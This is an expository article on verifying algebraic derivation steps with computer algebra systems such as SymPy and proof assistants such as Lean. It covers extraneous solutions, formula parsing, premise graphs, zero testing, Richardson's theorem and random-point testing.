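# Checking algebraic steps with computer algebra and proof assistants

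## What it means to check an algebraic step

A derivation is a written chain of mathematical steps from given facts to a result. In each step, the writer draws a conclusion from particular earlier lines, called the premises. For example, the writer might conclude x = 3 from the premise 2x = 6. Checking the step means finding out whether the conclusion follows from the premises. A reader can do this by eye, or use a computer algebra system, which calculates with formulas, or a proof assistant, which verifies proofs.

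A computer algebra system manipulates formulas exactly. It keeps √2 as √2, whereas a pocket calculator turns it into 1.414, and it can expand or factor an expression whose letters have no values. SymPy, a free system that Ondřej Čertík started in 2005, does this in the programming language Python. To test whether (x + 1)² equals x² + 2x + 1, a user subtracts one side from the other and has SymPy work out whether the difference is zero. The answer is dependable for polynomials like these, but SymPy may not find one for more complicated expressions. *SymPy* (2016), the paper that describes the system, warns that "simplification" has no rigorous mathematical definition and that the general-purpose command for it relies partly on rules of thumb.

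A proof assistant is software that mechanically checks every inference in a proof. People or programs write both the statement and its proof in a formal language. Lean is a widely used proof assistant. A small part of it, the kernel, checks each finished proof, so a user who trusts the kernel doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of an algebraic step, in which a writer concludes that a is greater than c because a is greater than b and b is greater than c. In Lean, this step becomes a theorem with three variables, two premises and one conclusion. The theorem must also state explicitly that a, b and c are real numbers.

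Autoformalization uses a program, usually a language model, to translate ordinary mathematical writing into a formal statement in Lean or a similar language. The translation is a weak spot because the model can correct a wrong step while translating it, and Lean then proves the corrected step instead of the original.

### Why readers pass over slips

Algebra errors are usually hard to spot. If someone expands the square of x + 1 as x² + 2x − 1, the line has the same letters and powers as the correct one. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) counts an error as a pure sign error only when the value has the right magnitude but the wrong sign. It draws on LinAlg-Bench, a set of 660 linear-algebra problems on which ten frontier language models produced 6,600 solutions, 1,156 of them wrong. Sign errors dominated exactly where the models were still carrying out the algorithm, so a reader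 who checks only whether the method is sensible will not find them.

People do tend to read this way, at least early in their training. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians as they judged short proofs. These were mostly arguments in words and symbols, not line-by-line algebra, so the comparison is loose. One proof relied on the claim that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. This is false for 9, whose only prime factor is 3. All the mathematicians rejected the proof, but 45% of the students accepted it. The students also spent 55% of their time looking at formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians' eyes moved between lines about 50% more often than the students', mostly back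 and forth between adjacent lines. Inglis and Alcock interpreted this as a search for the unstated reason that connects one line to the next.

Fluent writing makes errors harder to notice. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, describe language models' mistakes as often "confidently written and hard to spot". Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 177 people learning introductory statistics used a chatbot where researchers had planted factual errors. The learners had a textbook, a search engine and a small cash bonus for reporting problems, but still had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, attribute such misses to overtrust, cognitive overload and a preference for short-term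 gains.

Language models are not reliable checkers of algebraic steps either. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) gave three open models worked solutions of equations as simple as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. The models accepted 92 to 98% of correct solutions that took the usual route, but rejected 76 to 85% of correct solutions that took a detour, such as first doubling both sides. They also missed real errors. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, misjudged the working in about 28% of detoured solutions with a planted mistake that carried through to the answer. Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that the models were partly matching a familiar template. These models are small, and stronger ones would presumably do better on school algebra. But *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving research-level results, reports that a model checking proofs by the same model, even in a separate session,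 shared the prover's habits of reasoning and often missed subtle flaws. A computer algebra system or proof assistant does not share those habits.

### An equation with one solution too many

Take the task of solving √(x + 3) = x + 1 over the real numbers. A typical solution squares both sides, collects the terms and factors:

1. √(x + 3) = x + 1
2. x + 3 = x² + 2x + 1
3. x² + x − 2 = 0
4. (x + 2)(x − 1) = 0
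5. x = 1 or x = −2

Every expansion and factorization here is correct, but −2 is not a solution. Both sides of line 1 equal 2 when x = 1. When x = −2, the left side is √1 = 1 and the right side is −1. To find what went wrong, we have to identify which of three kinds of claim each step involves.

An **identity** is an equation that is true for every permitted value of its variables. Examples are (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1 and x² + x − 2 = (x + 2)(x − 1). Line 2 is also an equation, but it is a condition that only some values of x meet. At x = 0, for example, its left side is 3 and its right side is 1. A program that tested line 2 as an identity would report an error where there is none. Some steps are valid only if certain values are excluded. Cancelling turns (x² − 4)/(x − 2) into x + 2 only if x is not 2. An assumption like this, which a step needs but writers often leave out, is a **side condition**.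 SymPy treats a variable as a complex number by default, so it leaves √(t²) alone and replaces it with t only if the user has declared t to be, for instance, positive.

An **implication** is the claim that the new line follows from the old one. Line 2 follows from line 1 because equal numbers have equal squares. Line 1 does not follow from line 2, because different numbers, such as 1 and −1, can have the same square. At x = −2, for example, line 1 becomes 1 = −1, which is false, while line 2 becomes 1 = 1, which is true. According to Sangwin's *Reasoning by equivalence* (2019), doing the same thing to both sides always gives an implication, but the step is reversible only if the operation is injective, meaning that it never sends two different numbers to the same result. Adding 5 is injective, but squaring and multiplying by an expression that might be zero are not.

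An **equivalence** is an implication in both directions, so the two lines have the same solutions. Lines 2 to 5 are all equivalent. Equivalent equations need not contain equal expressions. For example, 2x − 2 = 0 and x − 1 = 0 have the same solution, though 2x − 2 and x − 1 are different expressions. Equivalence also depends on the number system. Over the real numbers, x⁴ = 9 is equivalent to x² = 3, but over the complex numbers the first equation has two further solutions.

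One step in the chain holds only in the forward direction, so the whole chain does too. Lines 1 to 5 prove that *if* x solves the equation, then x is 1 or −2. This is useful because it leaves only two numbers to try. Writing "the solutions are 1 and −2" also claims that both numbers solve the equation, which the work has not shown.

There are two ways to close the gap. The first is to substitute each candidate into line 1. Mazdarani and Toxtli's rules for a valid solution allow squaring provided that the writer later checks every resulting candidate against the original equation and discards the false ones. The second is to keep the information that squaring loses. In *An audited elementary algebra*, Sangwin replaces "A = B, so A² = B²" with a reversible rule for real numbers: A = B exactly when A² = B² and A and B are either both at least zero or both negative. A square root is never negative,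 so in the running example the rule adds the condition x + 1 ≥ 0 to line 2. This condition, x ≥ −1, still applies at line 5 and rules out −2. The more obvious condition, that the number under the root must not be negative, gives only x ≥ −3, which does not rule out −2.

Trained people make this mistake. Sangwin's 2019 chapter reports on 175 engineering students at a British university who worked on √(3x + 4) = 2 + √(x + 2). Squaring twice gives the candidates 7 and −1, but only 7 is a solution. Of the 85 students who found both candidates this way, 24 checked them against the original equation. The students almost never used logical connectives such as "if and only if", so a marker often could not have told whether a student meant an implication or an equivalence. The chapter also describes STACK, online assessment software that works out this relation itself. According to STACK's *The mathematics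 of equivalence reasoning*, it uses a computer algebra system to label each pair of neighbouring lines as equivalent, related in one direction only, or not equivalent.

The opposite mistake loses solutions. A student may take square roots of both sides of (2x − 7)² = (x + 1)², write 2x − 7 = x + 1 and get x = 8. The new equation implies the original equation but does not follow from it, so the other solution, x = 2, is lost.

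Two lines can be equivalent even if the writer's reason for going from one to the other is wrong. Sangwin gives an example that starts from x² − 6x + 9 = 0, rewrites it as (x − 5)(x − 1) = −2 × 2, matches the factors to get "x − 5 = −2 or x − 1 = 2", and ends at x = 3. All the lines have the same solution, but matching the factors is nonsense. Checking the lines tests only what the writer asserted, so it can pass a method that would fail on the next problem.

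### Holds, fails, undecided

A machine check of a claim ends in one of three verdicts. The claim *holds* if the tool confirms it, *fails* if the tool finds it false, typically by producing a counterexample, and is left undecided if the tool can do neither. "If √(x + 3) = x + 1, then x = 1 or x = −2" holds, and Lean can prove it. The converse fails because x = −2 satisfies "x = 1 or x = −2" but not the equation. In Lean, a refutation is a proof of the statement's negation, so the kernel checks it as rigorously as a proof that the statement holds.

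The third verdict, *undecided*, covers every other case, such as when the program cannot read the formula or runs out of time, or when the prover finds neither a proof nor a refutation. SymPy represents this verdict as None, alongside True and False. It returns None when asked whether a real number x is positive, since x may or may not be. It also returned None when asked whether π + e is irrational, a question that was still open when *SymPy* appeared.

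An undecided step may be correct. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a SymPy-based comparison that failed to match −4ni with −4in, which differ only in the order of two factors and in the typesetting of the letter i. Some graders count such cases as errors. The grader in *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems, treats every timeout and parsing failure as "not equivalent". That may be tolerable for scoring final answers, where the designers wanted a fixed and predictable rule. In a derivation, it makes the author look for a mistake in a correct line, and a language model may abandon the correct step. Elimelech and colleagues' checker avoids this by interrupting a model only when a claim fails. It lets unreadable or slow cases pass without comment, but those steps remain unchecked.

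The verdict "holds" is also stronger from some tools than from others. In Elimelech and colleagues' checker, it means that both sides agreed at a sample of numerical values, which is good evidence but not proof. In Lean, it means that the formal statement has been proved, though that statement may not match the step on the page.

| Tool | What it takes in | What it returns | What the user must trust |
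|---|---|---|---|
| Computer algebra system (SymPy) | Two expressions, with any assumptions about their variables | Equal, different (often with a value that separates them), or no answer | The system's algebra or numerical sampling, and the choice of expressions |
| Proof assistant (Lean) | A formal statement and an attempted proof of it or of its negation | Acceptance or rejection of the proof; a rejected attempt leaves the statement undecided | The kernel, and the match between the formal statement and the written step |
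| Autoformalization | A step in ordinary mathematical writing | A formal statement, with no verdict on it | The translator, usually a language model |

A person or program must therefore split the derivation into separate claims before any checking tool runs, and decide whether each is an identity, an implication or an equivalence, and under what side conditions. Claimed equalities go to the computer algebra system first, because that check is quick and needs little translation. Steps that depend on premises, inequalities or cases go to Lean, and each Lean statement must be compared with the original wording before anyone relies on the result. It makes sense to combine the verdicts only after these checks, keeping track of undecided steps and making sure the conclusion goes no further than the steps support. A derivation can pass all these checks and still be wrong if it starts from a false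 model of the problem or applies a theorem whose conditions do not hold.

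## Turning written mathematics into claims a program can test

Splitting a derivation into claims also means finding the earlier lines each claim depends on and rewriting its formulas in a notation the software can read. Mistakes in this process are easy to confuse with mistakes in the mathematics, since a misread formula can make a correct step fail the check. If the program misses a claim, nobody learns that it went unchecked.

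### Finding the claims

Derivations usually mix sentences with formulas in LaTeX, the typesetting language that mathematicians and language models use. Splitting this text into sentences rarely splits it into individual claims. For example, the sentence "Squaring gives x + 3 = (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1, so x² + x − 2 = 0" contains three claims: that the squared equation follows from the original, that the expansion is right, and that collecting the terms gives the last equation.

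Chains of equalities are easy to turn into testable claims. Elimelech and colleagues' checker splits a = b = c into a = b and b = c and tests each pair. Comparing only the two ends would be quicker, but it would miss errors that cancel out. In (x + 1)² − 2x = x² − 2x + 1 − 2x = x² + 1, the first and last expressions are equal, but the middle one equals neither.

It is hard to tell whether an equation is a definition or a claim, because the formula can be the same in both cases and only the surrounding text shows which is meant. "Let x = θ/A" introduces an abbreviation, which can't be false. But if the previous line was Ax = θ, then x = θ/A is a conclusion, and it follows only if A is not zero.

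A language model can pick out the statements in a solution that need checking. Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, have a model rewrite each solution in a simple formal language and sort its statements into facts, assumptions, theorems, definitions and conclusions. Only the conclusions then need checking. Cornish and colleagues used GPT 5.2 to split 1,179 error-free solutions into 15,082 steps, about 13 per solution, and to label each step as a computation, a substitution, a declaration or one of four other types. They did not test the 2,298 steps that only declared something, such as "Let x = 5", but kept them as context because later steps rely on them. When GPT 5.2 reviewed its own sorting of declarations from other steps, it found no errors. A human check of 200 steps matched GPT 5.2's sorting in 95.5% of cases, so such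 labels are worth sampling by hand.

### What a pattern matcher does with the running example

Elimelech and colleagues extract formulas with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text, rather than with a model. Their extractor finds each formula as soon as a language model has finished writing it, then applies some rough filters. It drops equations with a bare symbol on one side, such as x = θ/A, assuming they are definitions. It also drops very short claims, and equations whose two sides contain different variables. The last filter is meant to remove equations to be solved, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0, where x appears only on the left. The extractor sends whatever remains to SymPy as an identity.

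Applied to the solution of √(x + 3) = x + 1, these rules give the following results:

| Line | What the extractor does | What actually needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1. √(x + 3) = x + 1 | Tests it as an identity, which fails | Nothing, since the problem supplies this line |
| 2. x + 3 = x² + 2x + 1 | Tests it as an identity, which fails | Line 2 follows from line 1, using (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1 |
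| 3. x² + x − 2 = 0 | Skips it, since x is on one side only | Line 3 is equivalent to line 2, using (x² + 2x + 1) − (x + 3) = x² + x − 2 |
| 4. (x + 2)(x − 1) = 0 | Skips it for the same reason | Line 4 is equivalent to line 3, using x² + x − 2 = (x + 2)(x − 1) |
| 5. x = 1 or x = −2 | Skips it, since x stands alone | Line 5 is equivalent to line 4, because a product is zero only if one of its factors is |

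The extractor tests only the two lines it should have skipped, so the checker would interrupt a writer who had made no mistake. The identities the solution depends on are never written as equations, so no search pattern can find them. A program has to construct them by comparing neighbouring lines, as STACK does.

The filters also make the extractor miss real errors. It ignores sin²x + cos²x = 1 because the two sides contain different variables, and it would ignore the false sin²x − cos²x = 1 for the same reason. It also never tests results of the form "x = …", which is how most school algebra problems end. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that the filters discard some valid checks, and that testing a formula without its context can reject claims that hold under the problem's assumptions.

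These faults probably matter less on the problems used to test the checker, because much of the working rewrites one expression step by step. The problems come from Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer's *ASyMOB* (2026), a benchmark of integrals, limits, series and similar tasks. The checker raised the accuracy of three models on these problems by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points. A derivation that is mostly equations to be solved needs an extractor that considers the lines around each formula.

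### Giving each step its premises

A dependency graph records which earlier lines each step uses. Each line is a point, and an arrow runs from each premise to the step that relies on it. Lines 1 to 5 of the running example form a single chain. Suppose the writer adds line 6, "so x = 1". This step needs line 5, which leaves only 1 and −2, and line 1, which rules out −2. If the graph lacks the arrow from line 1, the program has to test whether "x = 1 or x = −2" implies x = 1, and it will find the counterexample x = −2 and reject a correct step.

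A superfluous premise usually does less harm than a missing one, because a conclusion that follows from two lines still follows when a third is added. The exception is when the third line contradicts the others, since any conclusion follows from a contradiction. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) define a step's premises as a minimal set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. They too regard a missed premise as the more serious fault. On competition problems from the MATH dataset, the open model Llama 3.1 70B found 97% of the premises, but only 70% of those it named were needed. Asking about each earlier step separately, instead of requesting the whole list at once, raised GPT-4o's share of premises found from 94% to 99% on correct solutions, but a quarter of the premises it then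 named were superfluous.

Most steps need few premises. Zhou and Zhang report that in almost all their solutions, no conclusion had more than four. Over a solution of n statements, a checker that reads only the premises therefore reads at most about 4n statements, whereas one that rereads everything up to and including the current statement reads 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. For 40 statements, that is at most about 160 compared with 820. The shorter input also makes language models more accurate checkers. Those tested by Mukherjee and colleagues identified errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately when they were given only the premises.

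Mukherjee and colleagues' definition does not work for wrong steps, since no set of premises verifies a false conclusion. For these steps, the graph has to record what the writer relied on, rightly or not. The prompt in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) includes this instruction and a sample solution that wrongly factors x² + 2x + 15 as (x + 3)(x − 5), which expands to x² − 2x − 15. The sample graph still has an arrow from the original equation to the false factorization, and a checker needs that arrow to find the error.

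Projects can also differ on whether the graph includes the problem statement. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), the question is step 0, so any later step can cite it. Cornish and colleagues' prompt leaves the problem statement out, so a checker must supply it separately. In the running example, the words "over the real numbers" appear only in the problem statement.

Writers leave some premises out. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) forbids the model that builds the graph to invent steps or facts, which keeps the graph true to the text but leaves these gaps unfilled. When earlier statements neither imply nor contradict a step, *VeriCoT* (2025) has a language model propose premises from the problem or from common sense, and keeps those consistent with what it has already accepted. In algebra, consistency is a weak test. Dividing both sides of (x − 2)(x + 1) = 0 by x − 2 is valid if x ≠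 2, and the equation doesn't contradict that assumption, but the assumption excludes the solution x = 2. A program that supplies a premise should therefore report it along with the verdict.

Some faults in these graphs are easy to catch automatically. *DAG-Math* (2025) requires every arrow to come from an earlier step, and the graph to have exactly as many steps as the original. These rules can't catch an arrow from the wrong earlier step, so a reader has to check for that. Cornish and colleagues inspected 210 steps by hand and found 94.2% to 100% of them correct, depending on the dataset. The faults were missing arrows, unnecessary arrows and unnecessary steps, and none of them made a valid step invalid. However, all these solutions were free of errors, and muddled solutions, which most need checking, are presumably harder to map.

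### From typeset formulas to SymPy

LaTeX records how a formula looks, while a SymPy expression has to specify what it means. *Semantic Preserving Bijective Mappings for Expressions involving Special Functions* (2019), which describes a translator from LaTeX to computer algebra, points out that writers rarely mark multiplication. They may leave a space instead, but a space may also be there only for readability. So a(b + 1) could be a product or a function a applied to b + 1, and xy could be two variables or one variable with a two-letter name. Exponents can also be misread, because LaTeX raises only the next character unless braces group several together. Someone who types `x^10` gets x¹0 on the page. Parsing this as the tenth power relies on a guess about what the writer meant, though the guess is probably correct.

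Some letters can have two meanings. The earlier mismatch between −4ni and −4in involved the letter i, which can be the imaginary unit or an ordinary variable. If the parser takes it for a variable, the correct identity (1 + i)² = 2i fails, because at i = 0 the two sides are 1 and 0. If the parser takes every i for the imaginary unit, a sum over i = 1, 2, …, n becomes meaningless. Capital letters may stand for matrices, for which AB and BA can differ. In that case (A + B)² = A² + 2AB + B² is generally false, but a program that treats A and B as numbers will accept it. *CMT-Benchmark* (2025), a set of problems in condensed matter physics, needed a special parser for quantities whose order of multiplication matters.

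Other mismatches come only from presentation. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* gives two versions of a formula containing an infinite product, one indexed by n and the other by m. The choice of letter doesn't affect the value, but the SymPy-based comparison failed. One version also began with the words "The generating function is", which alone may have broken the comparison. The paper attributes another failure to the order of terms, with 1 + v² in one formula and v² + 1 in the other. SymPy sorts the terms of a sum automatically, so a likelier cause is the upright e in one version or the conditions on the variables written after both formulas. Punctuation can also cause mismatches. Shalyt and colleagues found a benchmark answer in which a stray comma had turned ½√x into "½, √x", a list of two answers.

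The designer of a checker can avoid many of these problems by restricting what people write. *fieldsmith* (2026), a program for calculations in field theory, accepts only part of LaTeX and has a fixed rule for each ambiguity. It treats a superscript as an index if the user has registered the symbol as having indices, and as a power otherwise. It treats the letter g as the metric when indices follow it, and as a coupling parameter otherwise. CMT-Benchmark has problem authors list their variables, parameters and functions in advance and instructs models not to introduce others. Such restrictions work well for new problems but help little with existing derivations.

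Another option is to ask the writer to give the mathematics as code. The prompt in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) has the model write its answer in SymPy syntax, where `I` is always the imaginary unit and `*` always marks a product. That removes the ambiguity, but if the derivation also contains a LaTeX version, someone still has to confirm that the two match.

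### Fixed parsers and language models

A deterministic parser applies the same rules every time. When it can't read a formula, it normally reports an error, and the step stays undecided. *HARDMath2* (2025) used this behavior to show students writing problems in a spreadsheet immediately when the program couldn't parse a model's answer. It is more dangerous when the parser misreads a formula, for example by treating the imaginary unit i as a variable. It will then repeat the mistake throughout the derivation, although the repetition also makes the mistake easier to trace.

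A language model handles odd notation and words inside formulas better, but it may correct the error that the check was supposed to find, as can also happen in translation into Lean.

ASyMOB combines the two methods. It uses search patterns to extract the final answer from a model's response, which worked in 98% of cases, and then tries to read the answer with SymPy's LaTeX parser. When the parser fails, in about 9% of cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites the formula as SymPy code. Gemini receives only the formula, so it has little context for correcting the answer. The whole translation stage produced a usable SymPy expression 96.1% of the time, but some of these expressions may not match the original formula.

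McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Correctly Interpret Equations with Errors?*, measured how accurately models translate written equations into a form a program can test. They had open models extract the equations, in SymPy format, from 200 typed answers to one Australian Physics Olympiad question. Z3, a solver that decides whether a set of conditions can all be true at once, then compared each list of equations with the one human markers had extracted. The two largest models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek 672B, scored highest, at 88%, after comparing and revising their answers. The target was 96.5% because the markers found the other 3.5% of answers ambiguous. Thirty of the 200 responses were blank and needed no model, so the score on the rest was nearer 86%. Newer models would presumably do better.

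Both models had accepted the 24 remaining errors. Nine arose when a student referred to an attachment that the models did not have. In one of these, the entire response was the name of an image file, and the models agreed that it contained two standard equations of motion. Six errors involved undefined symbols, such as s where the standard format required S. The models missed equations in four cases, added them in three and misinterpreted the student's meaning in two. A second model therefore offers limited protection against invented equations, since it may invent the same ones.

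In one of the two misunderstandings, a student wrote S/u = (0.5S/v + w) + (0.5S/v − w). The markers saw from the next line that the student meant 0.5S/(v + w) + 0.5S/(v − w), so they counted the model's literal copy as an error. That is reasonable for awarding marks, but a program that checks derivations should keep the literal version and let the step fail, because the line on the page is wrong. The writer can then add the missing brackets.

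Exact computation does not prevent transcription errors. *Sketchpad* (2026), which describes a system for certified arithmetic, bounds the chance of a wrong answer by the sum of the chances that a computation is wrong, that the system has transcribed the problem wrongly, and that it has combined the results wrongly. Its certificate removes only the first. The chance of a transcription error also grows with the length of a derivation. If a program transcribes each formula correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will transcribe 20 formulas without error only about 67% of the time.

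Zhou and Zhang's worked example contains such an error. The task is to show that if f = 3ˣx² − 3ˣy − 3ˣ + x² − y − 1 is negative, then x² < y. The example factors f as (3ˣ + 1)(x² − y + 1), where the last sign should be a minus. Z3 correctly confirms the claim for this wrong expression, and the example ends with the verdict "True". But the claim is false for the original f, because when x and y are both 0, f is −2 and x² is not less than y.

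Comparing the calculation with the source can catch some of these errors before it runs. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) included this check in its test of automated reviewers for scientific papers. GPT-4.1 turned each numerical error that a reviewer alleged into a calculation, and Python ran the calculation only after a second, independent call confirmed that the numbers appeared in the paper. Putting the same numbers into both versions is often enough to check a rewritten formula. In Zhou and Zhang's example, setting x and y to 0 gives −2 for the original expression and 2 for the factored one.

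## Testing a claimed equality with computer algebra

Once SymPy has read both sides of a claimed equality A = B, a **zero test** checks whether A − B is zero for every permitted value of the variables. The test doesn't depend on how the writer got from A to B, so it is useful even to people who prefer to do their own algebra. *Exploring SymPy*, an essay by a SymPy user, mentions a research group that calculates by hand and then has a computer expand the original and final formulas to confirm that they match.

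A program can use algebraic rules to reduce the difference between the two sides of an equality to 0, or it can calculate that difference at particular points. The first method can show that the equality holds, and a single permitted point where the difference isn't zero shows that it fails.

### Rewriting the difference

Polynomials are the easy case because they have a **normal form**, a standard way of writing them that is the same for all equal polynomials. The program finds it by multiplying out the brackets and collecting like terms. For example, to test the claim (x + 1)² = x² + x + 1, it expands the left side to x² + 2x + 1 and subtracts the right side. The difference is x, so the claim is false. If the difference were zero, the claim would be true. A nonzero difference always means the claim is false, because a nonzero polynomial in one variable has at most as many roots as its degree,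 and the two sides disagree everywhere else.

The same test works for rational functions, which are fractions of polynomials. The fractions a/b and c/d are equal, wherever both are defined, exactly when ad − bc expands to zero. SymPy's `cancel` command puts the difference between the two sides over a common denominator and removes common factors, so it simplifies 1/(x − 1) − 1/(x + 1) − 2/(x² − 1) to 0.

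These tests are decisive only if the coefficients are exact. Python stores 0.1 as a rounded binary number, and 3 × 0.1 comes out slightly larger than 0.3, so 3(x + 0.1) − (3x + 0.3) leaves about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0 and a correct step appears to fail. Writing the decimals as fractions, with `Rational(1, 10)` for 0.1, avoids the problem. SymPy's `==` can also reject a correct step because it checks whether two expressions have the same structure. For example, it returns False for (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1.

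Some equalities hold only because of an earlier line. If x² = 2, then x⁴ = 4, but x⁴ − 4 is not zero for every x. The program should instead check whether x⁴ − 4 is a multiple of x² − 2, the difference between the two sides of the premise. Here x⁴ − 4 = (x² − 2)(x² + 2), so SymPy's `rem` command gives a remainder of 0. Gröbner bases, which SymPy can also compute, extend this method to several premises and variables. A nonzero remainder does not refute the step, however. For example, x² = 0 implies x = 0, but dividing x by x² leaves a remainder of x.

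For formulas with roots, logarithms or trigonometric functions, people often use `simplify`, SymPy's general-purpose command. If it reduces the difference between the two sides to 0, the claim holds under the assumptions SymPy used. If it doesn't, the two sides may still be equal. Shalyt and colleagues found that SymPy failed to reduce two of their five harder expressions equal to 1. One was sinh(log(Qx + √(Q²x² + 1)))/(Qx). The logarithm is the inverse hyperbolic sine of Qx, so the numerator is Qx.

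### Richardson's theorem

Better rules would fix that example, but no set of rules can fix them all. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can recognize zero in a fairly ordinary class of formulas. Weisstein, in *Richardson's Theorem*, gives the exact statement. Let R be the class of expressions that one can build from:

- the rational numbers, π and ln 2
- the variable x
- addition, multiplication and composition (putting one expression inside another)
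- the sine, exponential and absolute value functions

No program can determine, in a finite number of steps, whether E is zero for every real x for every expression E in R. The question of whether E = 0 is therefore recursively undecidable.

According to *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975* (2025), Richardson's result was a little controversial at the time because it included the absolute value. Without it, his argument shows only that no program can always decide whether E is ever negative. But the absolute value comes up in ordinary algebra, since √(x²) equals |x| for every real x.

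*Undecidable problems* (2012) explains how the absolute value turns a question about signs into a question about equality. Since |f| = f exactly when f is never negative, a program that could always decide whether the two are equal could also decide whether f is ever negative. The sine function is zero only at whole-number multiples of π, so a formula in real variables can use it to pick out the whole numbers. Deciding the sign question would therefore also decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, which no algorithm can do. Later work, including *The removal of π from some undecidable problems involving elementary functions*, reduced the constants and functions needed for this result. The sign question is undecidable even for functions built from integers, x, addition, multiplication and sine.

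Some trigonometric identities are still easy to check despite the theorem. For example, SymPy reduces sin²x + cos²x − 1 to 0. Every function in R is continuous, so if E is not zero everywhere, a program that tests more and more rational points at increasing precision will eventually find one where E is clearly nonzero. The search can run forever only if E is zero everywhere. In practice it has to stop at some point, and if it has found no nonzero value by then, the result is undecided.

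Equality can be difficult to test even for formulas without variables. *Calcium* (2020), which describes software for exact arithmetic, discusses a later procedure of Richardson's for numbers built with exponentials, logarithms and algebraic operations. The procedure always succeeds if Schanuel's conjecture is true, but it would run forever on a counterexample to that conjecture, which is a statement in number theory about exponentials. *What is a closed-form number?* adds that whenever the procedure stops, its answer is correct. *Calcium* reports that apparently no one had implemented it in full.

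### Testing at random points

Substituting numbers is quicker than rewriting the expressions, but the choice of numbers matters. Both sides of the false expansion (x + 1)² = x² + x + 1 equal 1 at x = 0, but at x = 1 the left side is 4 and the right side is 3. The two sides agree only at zero, which is probably the number a person would try first. Any fixed set of test points can miss an error in this way. For example, testing at 0, 1 and 2 would not reveal that x(x − 1)(x − 2) = 0 is false for other values of x.

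The **Schwartz–Zippel lemma** limits the probability that a nonzero polynomial is zero at a random point. *Simple generators of rational function fields* (2026) gives an upper bound of d/|S| for a polynomial of total degree d in any number of variables, when the value of each variable is chosen independently and uniformly from a finite set S with |S| elements. The total degree is the largest sum of exponents in any term, so x²y³ has degree 5.

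Suppose that A − B has degree at most 10 and that S contains a million numbers. If A and B are different, the chance that they agree is at most 10/10⁶ = 10⁻⁵ at one random point and at most (10⁻⁵)³ = 10⁻¹⁵ at three independent random points. The checker can bound the degree d of A − B without expanding it, because d is at most the larger of the degrees of A and B.

With one variable, the lemma holds because at most d of the |S| values can be roots. For two variables, write f as a polynomial in x whose coefficients are polynomials in y, and let k be the highest power of x. The coefficient of xᵏ has degree at most d − k, so a random y makes it zero with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If it isn't zero, f becomes a polynomial of degree k in x alone, and a random x is a root with probability at most k/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|. Repeating the argument covers any number of variables.

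*The Generalized Combinatorial Lason-Alon-Zippel-Schwartz Nullstellensatz Lemma* (2023) traces a special case of the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, in which S is an entire finite number system, to Øystein Ore in 1922. Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton in 1978, and Richard Zippel in 1979, proved a bound that uses the degree in each variable separately. *On zeros of a polynomial in a finite grid* (2015) notes that this bound does not imply the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, although people often treat the two as one result.

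10⁻⁵ is the chance that a false equality passes the test, not the chance that an equality that passes is false. The second chance also depends on how often the writer makes mistakes. If one claim in ten is wrong, at most about one in 900,000 of the claims that pass a single test is wrong. The lemma also assumes exact arithmetic, which is possible with whole numbers and fractions. For rational functions, the lemma applies to the numerator of the difference, and the checker has to pick a new point whenever a denominator is zero.

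Random testing is especially useful when expansion is impractical. The 20th power of a sum of eight variables has 888,030 terms when multiplied out, but evaluating it at one point takes seven additions and one exponentiation.

### Rounding errors and functions without a degree

For sines, exponentials and most roots, a program has to calculate approximate values and allow a small difference between the two sides. Shalyt and colleagues count two values as matching if their relative difference is below 0.002%, and repeat the comparison at five random points.

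A tolerance can let errors through. At x = 100, x³ + 1 and x³ differ by only 0.0001%, and the 0.002% tolerance would hide the missing 1 at any x above about 37. A missing constant is easier to notice at small test values and a missing high power at large ones, so it makes sense to use both.

Rounding can also make a correct equality fail a numerical check. For positive x, √(x + 1) − √x equals 1/(√(x + 1) + √x). Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so at x = 10¹⁶ it rounds x + 1 back to x. The left side becomes 0, while the right side is about 5 × 10⁻⁹. This loss of digits when subtracting nearly equal numbers is called cancellation. A relative tolerance also doesn't work when the exact value is zero, because any percentage of zero is zero. Python's standard sine function gives about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for sin π, so a check with a relative tolerance would reject the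 correct equality sin π = 0.

The remedy is to repeat the calculation with more digits, which SymPy's `evalf` command allows. If the two sides are equal, the apparent difference keeps shrinking as the precision rises. If the difference instead settles at a value such as 3 × 10⁻¹², it is probably real. But there is no fixed limit on the number of digits needed. *Calcium* gives the example of exp(−e^(−e^N)), which is never exactly 1. When N is 5, it differs from 1 by about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶⁵, and when N is 10, by about 10⁻⁹⁵⁶⁶. A program that calculates with 50 digits would find no difference in either case.

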